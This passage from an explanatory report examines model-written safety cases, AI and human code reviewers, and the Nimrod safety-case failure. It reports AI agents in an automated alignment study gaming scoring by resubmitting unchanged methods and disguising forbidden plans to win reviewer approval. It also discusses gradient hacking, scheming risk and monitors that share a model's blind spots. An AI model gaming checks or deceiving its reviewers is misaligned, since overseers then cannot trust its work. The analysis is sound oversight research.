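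A programmer who writes both code and tests has the same problem on one project. A widely used model could repeat its misreading on many projects at once, and comparing the projects wouldn't expose the error because they would all contain it.

### The argument about correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole bodies of research. Single outputs can contain the errors described earlier, but they argue that people can also combine sound results into an unsound conclusion. The conclusion they have in mind is an estimate of the probability that the next AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). A safety case is one way to present such an estimate.

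In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers were independent, the risk would look very low. But they might all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, none of the ten supports the conclusion. Each paper may have described its own uncertainty correctly, but it is a mistake to combine them as though their uncertainties were unrelated.

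Bowkis and colleagues attribute the correlations to the fact that the agents' human reviewers share biases, researchers share methods and assumptions, and the agents themselves share weights, training data and reward models. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique to inspect a model's internals. Someone who compares the papers only in pairs can miss others. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts to record: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

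The links can also change suddenly. If the new model learned to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking), the arguments in every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

Relying on fewer papers would make the links easier to follow, but an agent choosing the papers could misjudge which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that assign probabilities to claims and to the dependencies between them. Building one would require a safety case's writers to write down the 5% in the calculation above. But the network can't include a dependency that nobody has thought of, and the pump's project team hasn't thought of the hour boundary. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how strong the correlations are, but they propose testing how well agents predict sets of related events.

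### From the coverage sentence to the top claim

The pump's safety case turns a true coverage report into a false statement about patients in a few steps.

| Level | Content | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The tests executed 100% of the branches in the dose check | Yes |
| Justification | Full branch coverage "verifies the hourly limit" | No |
| Claim | The pump never gives more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes | No |
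| Higher claim | The pump's makers have controlled the over-delivery hazard | No |
| Top claim | The pump is safe for use on patients | No |

The error starts in the justification and appears in more general terms at each level above it. A software engineer who opens the test file can see that neither test crosses the hour, but a board member who reads only the last two rows sees nothing about tests. The team may also mark over-delivery as closed in its hazard log, where engineers track each hazard and what they have done about it. After that, people are likely to cite the log instead of the tests.

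Good evidence about the battery can't make up for a false justification of the over-delivery claim, because the top claim needs both claims to hold. A second protection against overdose might, if it were independent of the first. Suppose the pump also has an alarm that sounds when a patient receives more than 10 mg in an hour, and that a model wrote it to read the same running total as the dose check. At 11:01 the patient has received 18 mg in two minutes, but the running total is only 9 mg, so the alarm doesn't sound. The same fault has disabled both overdose protections listed in the safety case.

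A product can be safe even if a justification in its safety case is false. If the program had added up the last 60 minutes correctly, the coverage sentence would still have been a bad argument, but the claim it was meant to support would have been true.

### The Nimrod safety case

People accepted unsound safety cases long before language models could write them. On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the cause as leaking fuel that touched a hot pipe. The design had allowed fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees since the 1960s, and the crew could not get to the part of the fuselage where the fire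 started.

The aircraft had a recent safety case, which stated that it was safe. According to the Review's account, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

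BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", and did not disclose this when it handed over its work in 2004. Haddon-Cave says the hazard that destroyed XV230 was among the 40%. BAE Systems had also failed to deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in that part of the aircraft, where fuel and very hot pipes were close together. An argument that an aircraft is safe needs every serious hazard to be under control, so one open hazard of this kind was enough to defeat it.

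Several reviews should have caught the problem. Haddon-Cave recalls that officials signed off the supposedly complete safety case "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the MOD accepted the work with little challenge, and that neither the MOD nor QinetiQ asked the questions that might have exposed the gaps. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. QinetiQ's independence from the manufacturer made no difference without a proper examination of the hazards.

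In a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE Systems said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. QinetiQ said that it would learn from the report. BAE's objection concerns the cause of the fire and does not explain the open hazards.

According to the Review, the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record did not show that the aircraft were still safe, since by the early 2000s they were older, harder to maintain and in heavier use than for much of that time. The fleet had also had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people grew used to instead of treating them as warnings.

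Haddon-Cave calls safety cases like this "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argue that a system is safe instead of asking how it might not be. Engineers try to counteract this confirmation bias with eliminative argumentation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely the engineer Nancy Leveson's criticisms match Haddon-Cave's. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is one of the sharpest critics of the method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite her as saying that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. They think some objections to safety cases rest on false premises but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, saying researchers have shown that avoiding the bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible".

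The same weaknesses had appeared in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave adds that outside consultants produced very long safety cases partly to justify their invoices. Length was a poor sign of careful work even then, and a model can now produce a long safety case at almost no cost.

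Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, but Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD considered risk cases and rejected them. He endorses a warning by Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN, that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance to inspectors.

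### Models in developers' own safety evidence

The Nimrod inquiry could work backwards from a crash to the document that should have prevented it. The argument about AI safety cases is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors by current models, but no accident traced to a false justification that a model wrote for a safety case.

Such an error is already possible, because developers use models to produce evidence about models. As described earlier, OpenAI used a model to grade GPT-5.5's coding sessions, and Anthropic ran an automated audit of its September 2026 model.

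In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and hallucination. People chose the faults and the benchmarks, and models did most of the other work. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

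| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Propose a method and write the code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Check the code for banned shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.8, as a monitor |
| Compare the written description with the code | A second monitor |
| Score the trained model | A separate evaluator, with language models judging some answers |
| Confirm suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |

Some of the checks deal directly with false justifications. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining and justifying its method. The system froze the text before any results came in, so an agent couldn't adjust its reasons afterwards. The second monitor rejected a method if the code differed materially from the description, or if the description left out a detail needed to repeat the work. These checks target misstated artefacts and some omissions. The researchers separately tested whether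 a good score supports a claim of safety, using a benchmark that the agents never saw and Petri, an automated tool that acts out difficult scenarios with a model.

The leading method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults. The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers had made proposals. But the paper acknowledges that the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, and that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates the agents' advantage.

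The monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get the reviewer's approval. Unlike the coverage sentence, these eight were deliberate attempts to mislead. None of the disguised methods ranked in the top three.

Opus 4.8 confirmed those 39 cases in work by other copies of Opus 4.8. If the model doesn't recognise some practice as a fault, the agent may use it, the code monitor may approve it and the final reviewer may clear it. A safety case could describe this as three layers of scrutiny, although they can all fail for the same reason. The count can't show how many cases all three layers missed.

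The agents in the study also converged heavily on the same approaches, which is a sign of the correlation that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant published literature, though the agents could also read each other's results on a shared forum. Removing the forum appeared to lower performance in a single trial, so sharing results may make agents more productive but their work less independent. Agents that use the same method don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but their results deserve much less weight than the same number of independent results.

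In a smaller experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours on this and tested more than 50 solutions. The best reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, whereas the main experiments used Petri only as an untouched test, so the 65% is weaker evidence that the improvement would carry over to other situations.

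The researchers acknowledge that their results cover only faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that these measurements are stand-ins for how a model behaves in use. They didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they checked for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They also say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to report.

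Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because a method's success is measured by benchmarks fixed in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. This removes one opportunity for a persuasive but wrong explanation to influence the result. But somebody still has to judge whether a benchmark is relevant to real alignment before its score can support a claim in a safety case, and Bowkis and colleagues identify this as one of the hardest judgements in the field.

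Outside reviewers face this difficulty too, because much of their evidence is a model's behaviour on tests. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned earlier, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so a safety case that cited only the lower figure would present a disputed judgement as a measurement.

### The critique of frontier AI safety cases

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They reasoned that papers proposing safety cases for frontier AI cite the method's use in aviation, nuclear power and other industries as justification, and that this record no longer supports the proposal if developers leave out the techniques those industries use.

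Their main complaint is that developers tend to argue for safety only once a model is finished. They want a record that runs from the first design decisions to the system's retirement and lists each hazard, each attempt to reduce it and a named owner for any remaining risk. They also object to dividing the work into pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at the next.

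Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards unclear. One influential proposal includes only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A model that has learned a slightly wrong goal might do little damage in one setting and a great deal in another, so they ask when the wrong goal becomes a hazard and who decides.

The Nimrod safety case supports their point about timing. It was an attempt to reconstruct an argument for an aircraft designed decades earlier, and Haddon-Cave agrees with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that such reverse engineering is counter-productive. But Nimrod also weakens the appeal to established industries, because British military aviation accepted the document despite having experienced safety engineers and a formal safety case regime.

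Other critics would prefer less emphasis on safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning effects on how people reason, and that he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They also reject Bowen and colleagues' suggestion that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling argument, because military practice requires continued assessment until a system leaves service.

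The criticized papers already address part of the complaint. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss safety over a system's whole life, and that another founding paper says its framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. OpenAI's September 2026 post on safety cases for training goes further, because the documentation it calls for would bring the argument into development. But the post doesn't settle the dispute, since it still treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

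Neither side has much evidence that its preferred method catches more errors. Feakins and colleagues offer a worked example of a better argument but don't test it against the kind they criticise. Habli and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost, and Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique.

A longer record would help with false justifications only if its parts had different origins. For the pump, a reviewer could compare the program with a note that the clinical team wrote before any code existed, stating that the limit applies across the hour. If a model instead wrote a design record from the finished program, the record would describe the reset on the hour as intended, and the safety case would then contain a fourth document with the same misreading.

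## Trials of people and models as code reviewers

If a program, its tests and its justification all contain the same misreading of the requirement, comparing them with each other won't reveal it, so a code reviewer has to compare the program with the requirement itself. In controlled trials, researchers have planted faults in code and counted how many of the faults reviewers caught. Some trials also gave reviewers an explanation or a ready-made review to see whether it helped.

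### Programmers judging assertions and comments

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a postcondition (an assertion about what the function returns) written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and had to decide whether the postcondition was correct. Most postconditions had a comment explaining them in plain English.

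The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect postconditions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they rejected.

The hardest incorrect postcondition to spot was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It works for most inputs but fails if the first list contains a shared element twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. The infusion pump's dose check has a similar flaw, since it works except when two doses fall on either side of the hour.

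Comments didn't significantly improve accuracy, even when they described the postcondition exactly. Accuracy was lowest, at 54.3%, when the comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions, compared with 62.7% with no comment. These incomplete comments also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. However, the drop in accuracy was statistically significant only when compared with exact comments. The abstract attributes the drop to "low-quality explanations" in general, but the paper reports no such effect for plainly wrong comments. Incomplete comments may be harder to recognize as misleading because they contain no false statements.

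Experience made no measurable difference in Kaufman and colleagues' trial. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) summarises older research on code inspection, which found that expertise mattered most in finding defects. The functions in the trial were short and required no specialist knowledge, which may have left experts with little advantage.

Ten more programmers talked through 50 of these judgements. When they decided a postcondition was wrong, they usually worked through an input that would break it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A reviewer who doesn't suspect the pump's code may never try doses at 10:59 and 11:01.

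Other experiments measured trust or adoption instead of fault detection. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fuller explanations increased 34 participants' trust in AI review tools, but the experiment didn't test whether explanations help people detect bad advice. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) studied 173 programmers and found that AI-written comments significantly influenced how much AI-generated code they adopted, whatever their expertise.

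Labelling code as AI-generated may not make reviewers much more careful. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that the code author's job title biased reviewers' ratings but disclosing AI use did not. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated but did not examine it more closely.

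### Starting from an AI review

An AI-written review could help more than an explanation because it points to possible faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 people, 28 of them working developers, review small programs containing 48 planted issues. Participants started with no review, a review by GPT-4, or an ideal review that listed every planted issue. The researchers told them that the ideal review was also automatic.

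| Starting point | Planted issues found | Average time | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% (median) | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| Ideal review | usually 100% | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 in reviews written from scratch. The extra issues they reported were mostly minor. GPT-4 missed some serious issues, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

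The experiment had only 24 reviews per group, and the differences in time and confidence weren't significant. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. One of GPT-4's reviews reported no problems in a stopwatch program that contained four planted issues. That review was the closest thing in the experiment to a false justification, but too few developers started from it to measure its effect.

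### Models given a reassuring description

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text around a program changes a model's verdict on it. They gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with a known security vulnerability and 435 counterparts without one, and varied the accompanying text while keeping the code the same.

When the instructions mentioned that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays, the models' vulnerability detection rate was on average 25 percentage points lower than with neutral instructions. Attributing the code to a principal security engineer lowered detection by 7 to 17 points in four open-weight models but raised it in GPT-5.2.

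The researchers also told the models that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 28 points lower after "SAFE" than after "VULNERABLE", and its false alarm rate was 32 points lower. Six of the eight models moved in this direction, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 moved in the opposite direction.

False alarms rose and fell with detection, so the text mainly changed how readily the models flagged code. In the tests that varied the author, between 49% and 55% of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable. Flagging at random would have achieved 50%, so the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from the others to begin with. The study also limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

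*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a test by Thornton in which adversarial code comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though the test used only 100 samples. It also cites an experiment in which separating code from unverifiable comments protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments. For the pump, this would mean giving a reviewing model the code and the requirement but not the coverage sentence.

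Removing comments also removes useful information, but losing a comment based on faulty code may matter little. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that bug-fixing models did the same or slightly worse with comments generated from the buggy code, because such comments describe the bug as if it were intended.

### Models that reject correct code

A reviewing model can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested whether five models could tell, without running a program, if it met its written requirement. The study used more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP (another collection of short Python problems) and QuixBugs (algorithms with known defects). Each task had a correct program and a faulty one.

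The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table compares the simplest and longest prompts on HumanEval.

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
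|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

On all three benchmarks, every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the simplest one. GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct code on MBPP rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Asking for an explanation without a fix raised the rate in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in six.

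All three prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't inform the verdict. This weakens Jin and Chen's suggestion that the longer prompts encourage deeper auditing. The request for a fix may instead make the model more likely to judge that something needs fixing.

In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the reviewer claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. The reviewer added a condition that wasn't in the requirement in another 14.1%, claimed an error at a boundary in 13.2%, and misread the requirement in 11.7%. These explanations can sound like careful review, but the study didn't test whether they persuade people.

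The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected code that its own explanation supported. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually accepted code while describing a defect in it.

When the models correctly rejected faulty code, their explanations got the symptom right more than 90% of the time but matched the recorded bug type in only 38% to 75% of cases. The bug-type comparison is probably too strict. In the paper's example of a mismatch, the explanation identifies the faulty loop condition and describes what the loop should do instead, but it counts as a mismatch because it labels the bug "missing logic" when the recorded type is a wrong value.

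### Missed faults and false alarms

A stricter reviewer misses fewer faults but rejects more correct programs. The following illustrative counts are for 100 programs, 20 of them faulty.

| Outcome | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 8 | 18 |
| Faulty programs accepted (missed faults) | 12 | 2 |
| Correct programs accepted | 76 | 40 |
| Correct programs rejected (false alarms) | 4 | 40 |

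Of the 88 programs the lenient reviewer accepts, 12 are faulty (13.6%), compared with 2 of the 42 the strict reviewer accepts (4.8%). The strict reviewer also raises 36 more false alarms, which may be acceptable if engineers have time to investigate all 58 of its rejections and don't start dismissing them, as they might with invented defeaters.

A model can be too strict to be useful. Given 100 programs, 20 of them faulty, a model with GPT-4o's MBPP rates under the longest prompt would reject nearly all the faulty programs and about 70 of the 80 correct ones. Someone would then have to check about 90 programs, which is hardly less work than reviewing all 100.

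### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen tested a remedy that uses the model's suggested fix. When a model rejects a program, their filter runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o.

- If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the program.
- If only the original passes, the fix introduced an error and the filter accepts the program.
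- If only the fixed version passes, the filter keeps the rejection.
- If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts to judge the program.

The average share of correct programs that the five models rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The models generally accepted slightly more faulty code. For example, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for faulty code on HumanEval rose from 0% to 1.8%.

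The filter needs good tests, which the benchmarks supplied. For the pump, the filter could turn a correct rejection into a wrong acceptance. Suppose a model rejects the dose check and proposes adding up the doses from the last 60 minutes. The original and the fix both pass the pump's two tests. Unless one of the extra tests includes doses on both sides of an hour boundary, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the faulty program.

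### Models trained to criticise code

These models had no special training as reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained specifically to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train a GPT-4 model by RLHF.

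Training on raters' approval can reward a critique just for sounding expert, but these raters knew where a bug was and could check whether the critique had found it. They had no such information for judging the other problems a critique reported.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When they started from CriticGPT's critique, they found about as many problems as it did alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working unaided. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely outperform these models.

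CriticGPT could write longer or shorter critiques. The longer ones caught more real bugs but also reported more bugs that did not exist, which is the same tradeoff as between the lenient and strict reviewers above.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person with access to the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by that much 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

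The code in these tests was short, and each sample fit in a single file. More recent tests suggest that knowledge of the application matters as much as skill at finding bugs. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in page numbering, on every run. Its detection rate for bugs that depended on knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five reviews of a function that interpolates rates, Claude missed that the interpolation method was wrong, objected to an assumption about sorting, and declared the code correct.

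The reviewing models in that experiment didn't have the specification. Without the pump's requirement, a model would have little reason to object to the dose check either, since resetting a counter every hour is a normal way to limit a rate. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results are more useful as examples of the problem than as measurements of it.

### Whether reviewer and author share errors

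*The Specification as Quality Gate* extended the test to four models from three families, and detection rates again ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. A reviewer from another family may therefore catch some bugs that the family of the model that wrote the code misses.

The errors of different models are still far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n judges with the same correlation ρ between each pair gives the same result:

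n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If ρ stays at 0.21, no number of judges can provide as much information as five independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, as the number of judges grows.

A second reviewer is still useful at this level of correlation. As an illustration, suppose that two models each miss 20% of faults. Both would miss 4% if their errors were independent, and with a correlation of 0.21 both would miss

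0.2² + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.074

or 7.4%. That is nearly twice as many as under independence, but far fewer than the 20% a single reviewer misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, which supports choosing a reviewer from another family. Errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, so stronger reviewers may miss fewer faults but have more of their misses in common. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of model built for making decisions, even when the language models used more computation.

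These correlations come from models answering questions or grading work, so they don't directly measure how often a reviewing model misses a fault because it would have made the same mistake as the author. To measure that, researchers could have several model families review each other's faulty programs and their own, and check whether each family misses more of the faults in its own programs than the other families do.

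### Applying the results to safety assessors

A ready-made review will probably narrow a safety assessor's attention too. In Tufano and colleagues' study, experienced developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had picked out. OpenAI's contractors, also experienced, often removed the critic's comments but less often added their own. If a model's list of concerns about the pump omits the hour boundary, an assessor who starts from that list may be less likely to think of it.

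An assessor's confidence is also weak evidence that a justification is sound, since the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The programmers' 51% false acceptance rate shouldn't be used in calculations about assessors, because they spent only a couple of minutes judging postconditions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got wrong.

None of these trials tested whether a false account of a test suite makes an experienced assessor miss a fault. A trial could use the infusion pump example to test this. One group would receive the requirement, the code and the tests, and another would also receive the coverage sentence. If fewer people in the second group asked about doses on either side of the hour, the difference would measure how much harm the justification did.

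## A review procedure and how to measure what it catches

In several of these trials, the text that came with the code changed what reviewers looked at or how readily they objected. A review procedure can control what reviewers see and in what order. The eight-step procedure below combines practices from earlier sections.

1. Write down what would make the claim false, before opening anything the author wrote.
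2. Read the artefact and the requirement, and record a verdict, before reading the justification.
3. Trace every factual sentence in the justification to an artefact, and open that artefact.
4. Rerun the tests in a clean environment, on the exact version of the code that the safety case cites.
5. Give the requirement to someone who has not seen the code, and have them write tests from it.
6. Run mutation testing, and look into every change that the tests fail to detect.
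7. Search for defeaters, especially those that attack the step from the evidence to the claim.
8. Record the doubts that remain, with a named owner for each.

### How well tested the steps are

The combination is only a proposal, and the evidence for its parts varies. Writing tests from the requirement has the most direct experimental support, because models that had not seen the faulty program detected more of the hard faults than models that had. *The Specification as Quality Gate* adds an example close to the infusion pump, a planted bug that put the boundary of the "gas day", the gas industry's accounting day, in the wrong place. Test scenarios written from the industry's rule caught all 15 planted bugs in the three experiments, including this one. But the author knew where the bugs were when he wrote the scenarios, so a tester who didn't know would probably do worse.

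An experiment on what people overlook supports tracing sentences to artefacts. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals criticise a plan and a finished data analysis without AI help. The analysis contained eight planted defects. None of the 20 noticed one of these, a data-cleaning step that the text described but the code didn't perform. They also all missed that the write-up never stated the main result, that the correlations were almost zero. The researchers had asked only for a general critique and had told participants they didn't need to run the code. The experiment therefore shows why reviewers need to be told to trace claims, but it didn't measure how much that would help.

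Trials in which comments and ready-made reviews influenced reviewers indirectly support reading the artefact first. Researchers have tested mutation testing extensively, but on hard faults in model-written code it did little better than coverage. Practitioners who used a model to help search for defeaters kept about a third of its suggestions.

Common engineering advice is to write down what would make a claim false, rerun tests and record doubts, but none of the trials described so far measured how many errors these practices catch. Rerunning tests hardly needs a trial, because it directly exposes a report of a passing test run that never happened.

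### The eight steps on the infusion pump

The claim is that the pump never gives more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes, and the justification is the sentence about full branch coverage.

| Step | What the reviewer learns | Clock-hour fault |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what would make the claim false | Two delivered doses, less than 60 minutes apart, that total more than 10 mg | Found if the reviewer tries times on either side of the hour |
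| Read the code and requirement first | The code counts from the start of the clock hour, but the requirement covers any 60 minutes | Found if the reviewer compares the two closely |
| Trace each sentence | The coverage report supports "full branch coverage", but no artefact supports "verifies the hourly limit" | Missed, but the gap in the argument is visible |
| Rerun the tests | Both tests pass and coverage is 100% | Missed |
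| Write tests from the requirement | The pump delivers a dose that it should refuse | Found if a test crosses the hour |
| Run mutation testing | The tests miss two of the three small changes | Missed |
| Search for defeaters | A program that counts by clock hour would pass both tests | Found if somebody thinks of it |
| Record remaining doubts | The questions that are still open | Missed, unless somebody already has this doubt |

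Four of the steps can find the fault, but none is certain to. Rerunning the tests and mutation testing, the two steps that a tool can mostly run by itself, both miss it. A team that automated those two and skipped the rest would have a lot of accurate test data, but the fault would still be in the pump.

A test written from the requirement can find or miss the fault, depending on the times the tester chooses. Suppose the test requests 9 mg, requests another 9 mg half an hour later, and expects the pump to refuse the second dose. A tester who likes round numbers might choose 10:00 and 10:30. Both requests then fall within one clock hour, so the pump refuses the second and the test passes. If a program chooses the starting minute at random, half the time the requests fall on either side of an hour boundary and the pump wrongly delivers both. The chance that ten such tests, each with its own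 random starting minute, all miss the fault is about 1 in 1,000.

The reviewer's statement of what would make the claim false can serve as the pass/fail criterion for these tests. A tool can generate thousands of sequences of requests and check that the pump never delivers more than 10 mg in any 60-minute period. A pump that never delivered a dose would also pass, so the tests must also include requests that the pump has to fulfill.

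To find a defeater, a reviewer can try to describe faulty programs that would pass every test in the safety case, each of which suggests a new test. The present program is one example. If the earlier amount in each of the two tests was a single dose, a program that stores only the last dose would also pass. It would allow three doses of 4 mg in ten minutes, because it would never count more than 8 mg.

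The team might still not know what happens to the running total if a nurse resets the pump's clock or changes its battery. If so, the record should name someone to investigate, and the over-delivery hazard should stay open in the hazard log until that person has an answer.

### Formal proof and the wrong specification

A formal proof can replace some of the prose in a safety case. Engineers write the requirement as a mathematical statement, called a specification, and a proof checker confirms that the program satisfies it for every possible input. Persuasive wording has no effect on the checker, and the proof covers every sequence of requests instead of a few that a tester chose. For the pump, the specification should be:

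*For every time t, the doses delivered in the 60 minutes before t total at most 10 mg.*

Nobody can prove this about the present program, because it is false. A tool that searches for counterexamples could produce the doses at 10:59 and 11:01. But suppose that the model that misread "hourly" also writes the specification:

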